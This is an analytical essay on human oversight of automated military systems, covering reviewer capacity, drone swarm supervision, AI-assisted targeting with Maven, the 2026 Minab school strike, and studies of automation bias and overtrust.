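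Trading in the contracts paused for five seconds, and prices began to recover. An automatic safeguard at the exchange triggered the pause, which was too short for people to have arranged. War would be more dangerous than the market in that two hostile armies have no shared authority to impose a pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled thousands of that day's trades.

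Fighting between automated forces is in some ways slower than automated trading. A trading program can repeat an order thousands of times, but drones need time to fly and missile batteries run out of missiles. The comparison with trading therefore fits jamming and cyberattacks better than it fits tanks. There seems to be no confirmed case of two automated forces escalating the way trading programs can, so the argument that they might is based on reasoning and on accidents in other fields.

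### The 1983 false alarm

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. It had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

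Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, several minutes after the satellite alarm. If we assume that the radars would detect a real attack 95% of the time, finding no missiles would have lowered the probability of an attack from Petrov's estimate of 50% to about 5%. Waiting ten minutes for that evidence would have used up a third of the missiles' half-hour flight.

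Waiting helps only if the new evidence is independent of the old. Horowitz and colleagues describe another Soviet program of the time, VRYAN, which was meant to warn leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it reports that matched what the leaders already feared, and its assessments reinforced those fears. Waiting for more such reports would have made a false alarm more convincing.

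Petrov could not launch anything himself, so nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders would have retaliated if he had passed the warning on. One officer's good judgement also does not show that people generally do better than machines. The display had made his judgement harder. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a warning system should report what its sensor measured, in this case a flash, although a person would then need time to interpret it.

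The Soviet Union also reportedly used automation to give its leaders more time. Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a surprise attack, looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. Because retaliation was assured, leaders who received an ambiguous warning were under less pressure to fire before they lost their missiles. Accounts of Perimeter differ, and some former officials say the Soviet Union never put it into service.

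### Commitments on nuclear launch

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States issued a similar joint statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress made the principle of positive human action part of American policy in its defence law for fiscal year 2025. Russia does not appear to have made an equivalent public pledge.

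The international pledges are political statements with no inspections to verify them, and they differ in what they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American review also covers the work of informing that decision, which was Petrov's job in 1983. A state could keep a promise about the decision alone and still remove the watch officer and send the satellite's alarm straight to its president.

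None of these commitments sets a minimum time for the decision, so a president who has five minutes to judge an automated warning counts as being in full control under them.

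## Scale and the number of decisions one person can supervise

Even when no single decision is urgent, a reviewer can run out of time because there are too many of them. The staff needed for a steady flow of work is:

people busy at any moment = items per hour × hours per item

If each review takes half an hour, a thousand reviews a day require 500 hours of work. About 21 people must be working at any given time, day and night, which takes 63 people a day in eight-hour shifts without breaks.

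*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping operators within that limit raises the number needed from 63 to about 90.

Spare time also keeps the queue short. Suppose nominations arrive at random moments and one reviewer spends exactly ten minutes on each. If the work fills 70% of the reviewer's time, a nomination waits about 12 minutes on average before the check begins. At 90% it waits 45 minutes, and at 95% more than an hour and a half, by which time a mobile launcher has probably left. A commander who sees targets escape while their nominations wait can add reviewers or shorten the check, and shortening the check has no immediate downside for the commander.

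Faster software makes this choice harder. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official told Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply and the army uses all the extra speed to produce more nominations, it needs 50 times as many reviewers or must cut each 30-minute review to 36 seconds. If it uses the speed to prepare the same list sooner, it needs no extra reviewers.

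### What a longer check is worth

The launcher detector in the earlier example flagged 244 vehicles, 45 of which were launchers. At 20 seconds each, the pace one Israeli officer described for Lavender, one person could review them all in 81 minutes. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 41 hours, a full working week.

The table shows what reviewers might achieve at each pace. The shares of false nominations they remove are invented, and the table assumes they never reject a real launcher.

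| Time per vehicle | Total work | Share of false nominations removed | False nominations left | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 0% | 199 | 18% |
| 20 seconds | 81 minutes | 20% | 159 | 22% |
| 2 minutes | 8 hours | 60% | 80 | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 41 hours | 90% | 20 | 69% |

After the 20-second check, a person has approved every vehicle on the list, but nearly four out of five are still not launchers. An army could truthfully say that a human reviewed each target.

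A short-staffed unit can combine a quick check with a longer one. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 244 vehicles and then ten minutes on each of the 125 that remain, the work takes 29 hours instead of 41. The final precision is still 69%, provided the long check catches everything the short one would have caught.

A longer check is worth the time only if it brings in new evidence. Someone who studies one blurred picture for 10 minutes may catch no more errors than they would in 20 seconds.

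### How many machines one person can run

A nomination needs a reviewer's attention once, but a drone keeps coming back for more. Engineers estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling, from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that amounts to this:

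fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten. The operator helps each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again. The "plus one" is the drone the operator is helping.

In practice the drones don't take turns. Two will need help at once, so one has to wait, and sometimes the operator doesn't notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

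fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the same operator can handle four drones instead of ten. Cummings and Mitchell tested this correction for waiting time in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. It cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the main cause of waiting was that operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated version, where operators stepped in only for exceptions, the cut was 36%.

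Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a particular operator can manage. The uncorrected formula gives an even higher figure, because the ten drones it allows in the example would keep an operator busy every second. An operator who stays within the 70% limit can supervise only seven, even if no drone ever waits.

A long neglect time can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. A robot can also seem to be making good progress while it drives into a dead end. A person watching the map may see this and step in early, which uses attention that counts as free in the formula.

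### One operator and more than a hundred robots

An operator can supervise far more than ten machines if one command directs many of them. Suppose an order to search a city block takes a minute to prepare and goes to 20 drones. The interaction time is then three seconds per drone, and with nine minutes of neglect time the simple formula gives a fan-out of 181. This holds as long as the drones also need attention in groups, but a drone that has lost its link, or has found what may be an enemy fighter, needs individual attention.

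The American military has traditionally used at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. It contrasts this with DARPA's CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. A second DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), aimed to operate up to 250 air and ground robots together in a city. Two industrial teams built competing systems for it and tested them at army training sites with streets and buildings.

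In the final exercise, a commander on the team led by Raytheon BBN deployed more than 100 robots. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, chose from a set of prepared "plays" and adjusted each one to the situation. Drones with low batteries automatically requested replacements. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but that the commander still completed the missions.

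Adams says in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically at stressful moments, such as on a day with winds of 29 miles an hour. When Adams asked afterwards, the commander reported never feeling unable to continue. Adams had helped to develop the interface, so the evaluation was not independent, but part of the workload estimate came from sensors on the commander's body.

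The other team, from Northrop Grumman, put more vehicles under one operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one person controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The operator sketched areas and routes on a digital map, and the software divided the work among the robots. One opening plan needed only nine tactical commands.

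The operator had help from a commander, who decided what the swarm should do, a "health engineer", who dealt with faulty robots, and an operations officer, who ran the site with eight or nine support staff and a network specialist. Including the operator, that makes 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots each, so an army that planned today on one soldier per 174 robots would have too few people. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for support staff to shrink as the technology matures, which is plausible for jobs like changing batteries.

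The robots also did an easier job than the programme had intended. Navigation and sensor errors kept the ground vehicles from entering buildings, so the swarm mostly did reconnaissance. Printed tags stood in for fighters, bombs and medics. A robot could find out whether an object was hostile by reading the inner part of its tag, so nobody had to judge whether a real person was a fighter.

During one run with 100 robots, the swarm detected 600 of these objects in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If each detection had needed a 20-second check by a person, the checks would have kept ten people continuously busy. At one object every two seconds, a five-minute spell of overload would cover 150 detections. The OFFSET trials are good evidence that one person can send more than a hundred robots around a town and keep them working. Judging what the robots find is a different task, and the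 time it takes grows with the number of detections, however few commands the operator gives.

The number of drones also changes during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied this with 34 volunteers, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and they had to name its colour. They were less accurate when a clip had eight more drones than the one before, and more accurate when it had eight fewer, than when the number stayed the same. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, though the volunteers tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction.

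The participants were online volunteers doing a very simple task for a few seconds at a time, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be careful about handing a colleague's drones to an operator all at once. Hunt and colleagues also say that no universal limit on swarm size is practical, because fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm. A limit of 20 drones per operator, for example, could be needlessly strict for mapping a field and far too loose for choosing targets in a town.

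### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about staff savings comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS quotes an assessment of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell was widely considered the most efficient in American history.

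If both cells handled 100 targets in an eight-hour day, the older cell of 2,000 people would have put 160 hours of work into each target, and the newer one, with a hundredth of the staff, would put in 1.6. Much of the difference was surely clerical work that Maven removed. But many of the 2,000 people could also notice when something looked odd, and a smaller cell loses those chances to spot a problem unless it deliberately replaces them.

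The comparison is also uneven because the older cell worked in a war and the newer one in an exercise, where organisers choose the targets and know where they are. The quoted passage doesn't define "performance" or give the number of wrong targets in either case. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, so it presumably leaves out the people elsewhere who label images, retrain detectors and keep the databases current. If 180 such people did work that the older cell had done itself, the reduction in staff would still be large, but tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

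### The campaign against Iran

The war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of such a system. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CSIS says Maven helped with these strikes and that the total was ten times what was possible before the system existed, but it gives no source for the comparison.

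On 8 April the White House said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That is an average of about 340 a day, or about 325 excluding the first 1,000. The White House said all the targets were legitimate military ones, though news organisations had by then reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

These are counts of targets struck, and staff can prepare a target months or years before anyone strikes it, so we can't infer from the number of strikes on the first day whether the reviews were hasty. A thousand half-hour reviews take 500 hours. Three people could do them over the 25 working days before the war, at 20 hours a day between them, but doing them all in the last three days would take about 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

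Preparing early is risky because a building's use can change between the review and the strike. A force that works from an old list needs a second, shorter check just before the attack, and this is the check it is most likely to skip when a commander wants a thousand strikes at once.

Klare reports that Maven can take in damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. As American forces used up the targets they had prepared before the war, more of the daily total probably came from recent nominations, though the published figures don't show how many.

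### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Klare reports over 170. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) counts 168 students and 14 teachers among the dead. Early figures came from Iranian officials, and the American government had not confirmed them when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) in March. All these counts are below the nearly 200 mentioned earlier.

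The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. ARY News reports that the barrier between the two and the school's separate entrance date from 2016. Commercial satellite images show the work complete by 2017, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

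#### The investigations

By March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that US Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to work out the coordinates, ARY News reported, citing The New York Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

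Officials involved in the formal investigation described its findings to reporters in September, on condition of anonymity. They said the report had been nearly complete for several months. They attributed the strike to several problems rather than a single decision. The database was out of date, the order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalise targets, cuts had removed most of the staff who work on protecting civilians, and some personnel relied too heavily on Maven. This is the fullest account so far, but nobody outside the government can check it against the unpublished report.

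The same month, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission reached the same conclusion about a second strike that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

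A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but it was describing an internal finding. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility as of late September. In July, President Trump said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

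#### Automation's part

The record was wrong before any software processed it. According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to draw up such a list, which included judging how each target served the operation's aims. Much of that work now took several minutes.

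Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version did not do the check some users were counting on.

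| Question | What the published accounts support |
|---|---|
| Did a detector mistake the school for a military building? | No published evidence of this; the old database entry explains the error |
| Did the site pass through Maven? | Yes, according to officials involved in the investigation |
| Did software or a person rank it as a first-day target? | Unknown |
| Did reviewers see a recent image, and for how long? | Unknown |
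| Did people trust the software to catch old data? | Some did, according to the same officials |

In March, officials had told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Klare, writing in May, calls the role of AI unclear. The September account is compatible with both statements. In that account, people failed to correct the record, software then quickly moved it to the top of a list, and some people who might have rechecked it believed the software already had.

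The number of targets made the missing check more time-consuming, but it was still feasible. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The painted walls and the pitch had been visible for years, so there is a good chance that one of those analysts would have questioned the entry.

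Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job came closest to this, by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. At ten minutes a target, ten people could have looked at the whole list in about two days, while one person would have needed 21 days. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attribute partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. They also say it is unclear whether such a review, which was customary but not mandatory, would have led anyone to raise the alarm.

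### Why one error repeats

An analyst who misreads a vehicle affects only the targets that analyst reviews, but units that use the same model share its mistakes, because the software gives the same result for the same image and usually a similar result for a similar one. CSIS reports that Maven features still in development in 2024 are now in widespread use in every American military service.

A shared model can make fewer errors than analysts and still cause this problem. In an example with invented figures, 50 units together examine 100,000 civilian trucks, and 1,000 of these are of a type whose long tank looks like a launch tube from above.

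| | Errors on the long-tank trucks | Errors on the other 99,000 trucks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, wrong 2% of the time on every type | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| One shared model, wrong 90% of the time on long-tank trucks and 0.1% on others | 900 | 99 | 999 |

The model makes half as many errors as the analysts, so an army that looks only at the total will prefer it, perhaps rightly. But nine tenths of the model's errors fall on the drivers of one kind of truck. The analysts' errors are scattered, and when two units disagree about a truck, somebody may look into it. When the shared model mistakes the truck for a launcher, 50 units make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

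The same reasoning applies to human checks. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent. If both rely on the same old database entry, the second reviewer may add nothing. In the Minab case, additional reviewers working from the main database would have seen the same military label. The one analyst known to have noticed the changes had recorded them elsewhere.

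An opponent can also exploit a shared weakness. A paint pattern that hides a launcher from one unit's detector hides it from every unit with the same detector, so the opponent needs to find only one such pattern. If units used different detectors, the pattern would probably fail against some of them.

The Pentagon has begun to move away from relying on a single language model. Anthropic's Claude was the only one in Maven until a contract dispute in 2026. After the dispute, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who was concerned about losing a supplier, promised never again to be "single-threaded with any one model". Using several models would also help against repeated errors, but only to the extent that the models make different errors, and models trained on much the same material may well make some of the same ones.

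Retraining the analysts in 50 units to recognise the long-tank truck could take months, whereas engineers can correct a shared model and send the new version to every unit overnight. A faulty update spreads just as fast. The army can catch some faults early by first giving each new version to a few units and comparing their results with those of the rest, but the other units then keep the old errors for longer.

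## How people respond to machine advice

People can misjudge a machine's advice even when they have plenty of time and few items to review. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Researchers call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

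A single accident rarely proves that someone trusted a machine too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies, so someone who trusts an aid that is right 99 times in 100 isn't necessarily biased if they follow it the one time it is wrong. Rejecting advice can be reasonable too. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's software had good reason to, since more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had improved.

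Automation bias gets more attention than aversion. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because AI errors tend to look plausible, and partly because people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire just over seven minutes after the crew detected the plane.

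The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) traces the F-14 label to one stray reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator had set the ship's equipment to read replies from the distance of the airport, and the setting stayed there as the airliner flew away. The equipment once picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from another aircraft on the ground. The airliner remained labeled an F-14 even though the equipment never picked up the code again.

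The crew also got the airliner's height wrong. A petty officer kept reporting that it was diving towards the ship, and was shouting by the end. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing, as his own display would have shown. Navy medical specialists called this "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure an attack is under way dismisses data that don't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him, and later told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed.

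Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

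Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official record doesn't support that version. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still left to human judgement. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and course accurately, so the crew ignored correct data, which is slightly different from overruling correct advice. The crew made the opposite mistake when they labelled the aircraft an F-14, trusting a single instrument reading too much.

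### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot accidents in Iraq are a clearer case of trusting a machine too much. The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers fired. The following month, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of an American Navy jet. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in the two accidents. It began with an error in an automated aid, and an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

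That habit belonged to the organisation as much as to the soldiers. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that senior officers are responsible if they instruct personnel, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better judgement by the crew would be of limited help in such a case, because they can't check the machine's label for an aircraft if that label is their only information about it.

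### The Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that one missile hit the first jet after its two crew members had decided to eject. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet and exploded in the water. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

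The equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had broken down repeatedly. But the crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre without knowing about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared on the centre's screens as unknown contacts.

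In this case, the machine failed to label the jets as friends but did not label them as enemies, and the crew read too much into the missing label. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and a working IFF system labels 95% of friends and no enemies. A contact without a label then has only about a 5% chance of being a friend. If the system is broken and labels nobody, the chance is still 50%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the crew has to know whether the system works. The error resembles one of omission because the crew relied on a signal that never came, but here it led to an attack.

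Other evidence should have revealed the mistake. The investigation found "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Task & Purpose reports that it called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it. By contrast, Crowe had written that the Vincennes's captain had no other prudent course, given what he had in mind at the time.

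In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy mostly blamed human failings: too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning crew members who challenge a mistaken colleague. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, according to Air Force Times. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt.

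Accident reports explain how such errors happen but can't show how often, because nobody investigates cases where a crew correctly trusted or overruled its equipment. Experiments can measure how often they occur, though with much less at stake.

### Random advice on simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. Each participant commanded a simulated drone over 12 sites. At each site, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's advice, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

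The robot disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of who was right. They didn't know this, though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
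| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These figures are shares of decisions, so the online result doesn't mean that the robot swayed two thirds of the participants. Some may have deferred to it every time and others never.

The drop in accuracy also applies only to the half of the decisions in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy over all 12 sites fell to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online, which is still a large drop given that people could have ignored the advice. When the robot disagreed, online participants did worse than they would have by choosing at random.

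The robot's appearance made little difference. Students trusted a life-sized machine no more than a projection of it. Online, people changed their minds in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65% of those with a plain device that gave its verdicts in a text box. People's uncertainty about their own answers mattered more. Students who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who kept theirs had rated it at 66.

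People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. If soldiers behave the same way, bad advice to attack would mislead them less often than bad advice to hold fire.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to trust unreliable AI too much. They argue that participants might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty. But 12 sites gave participants little evidence for that inference. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree about four times in 12 with a person who was right 72% of the time, and by chance it would disagree six or more times in about one session in six. Participants also weren't told which answers had been right. It was therefore reasonable to defer to a partner that seemed competent, and online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves.

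The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to an adviser they can't check than of a general tendency to defer to machines. It also had no human adviser for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they say future studies should include soldiers.

### Nine thousand people in nine countries

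Horowitz and Kahn compared machine advice with human advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and the aircraft was partly hidden.

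In most rounds, participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher figures. If the adviser agreed in about half of the rounds, people may have changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. The human adviser was more persuasive than the algorithm when both were described as well tested, but less persuasive when both were described as still in testing.

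Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

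The curve is plausible, but its upper end rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right. Respondents who changed an answer also weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Most people were poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Taking random advice doesn't make someone who is guessing any less accurate.

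Among people with low practice scores, the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, but that knowledge was not randomly assigned, so they may also have differed in other ways.

Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers when an algorithm advised them, while those with perfect scores changed 18%.

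### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
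|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows differ mainly in which rounds they include. The 3.9% is 20 errors in all 516 rounds, but only about half of those rounds had wrong advice that cadets could follow, so the rate in those rounds is roughly double. The adjusted figures also account for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

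Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public sample. Cadets were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people.

The fourth row's evidence that cadets were just as prone to algorithm aversion may be weaker than it looks, because the paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easy round with an AI adviser, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got advice that agreed and kept his answer would count as averse. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence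 in one's own answer.

Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%. The estimates here assume that each group's first answers in the easy rounds were right as often as in practice, and that exactly half of the advice was right. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and in those cases it would have misled cadets about 10% of the time and the public about 35%. When the first answer was wrong and the advice right, cadets would have rejected the advice about half the time and the public about four fifths of the time. These estimates rest on small numbers, especially for the cadets, but they suggest that the finding of no difference in aversion could come from how the paper counts.

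The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but note that they can't prove this. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were good at identifying aircraft, since people who can see the answer need less advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only crudely.

The two groups also took the test three years apart. The public sample took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from being tested later. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a small bonus in course marks.

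None of these participants faced anything like combat. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes and showed one picture at a time. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, was directing a gun battle while his crew tracked the airliner, and one of his ship's two guns had jammed. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a target that the machine missed, because every chance to change an answer came with advice.

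### Why better machines can hide their errors

People find it harder to catch a machine's mistakes when it seldom makes any. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who seldom find a mistake may stop looking hard for one, as with rare targets in a search.

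Sensible reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose that an analyst working alone correctly tells launchers from trucks 90% of the time, that an aid does so 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the aid is right in about 92% of cases:

(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92

If the analyst has no other evidence, it is best to accept the aid's answer whenever they disagree. The final accuracy is then 99%, but the human review adds nothing because the analyst never corrects an error. With an aid that is right only 80% of the time, the analyst would be right in about 69% of disagreements and should overrule it.

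The more accurate aid is still the better choice. Even if the analyst catches none of its errors, it will misjudge only ten of 1,000 vehicles, while the analyst working alone would misjudge 100. But deferring to the aid becomes dangerous when conditions change. If snow cuts its accuracy from 99% to 80% and the analyst keeps deferring out of habit, 200 of the next 1,000 judgements will be wrong, twice as many as if the analyst had ignored the aid. The war in Ukraine showed that detectors can lose much more of their accuracy than that.

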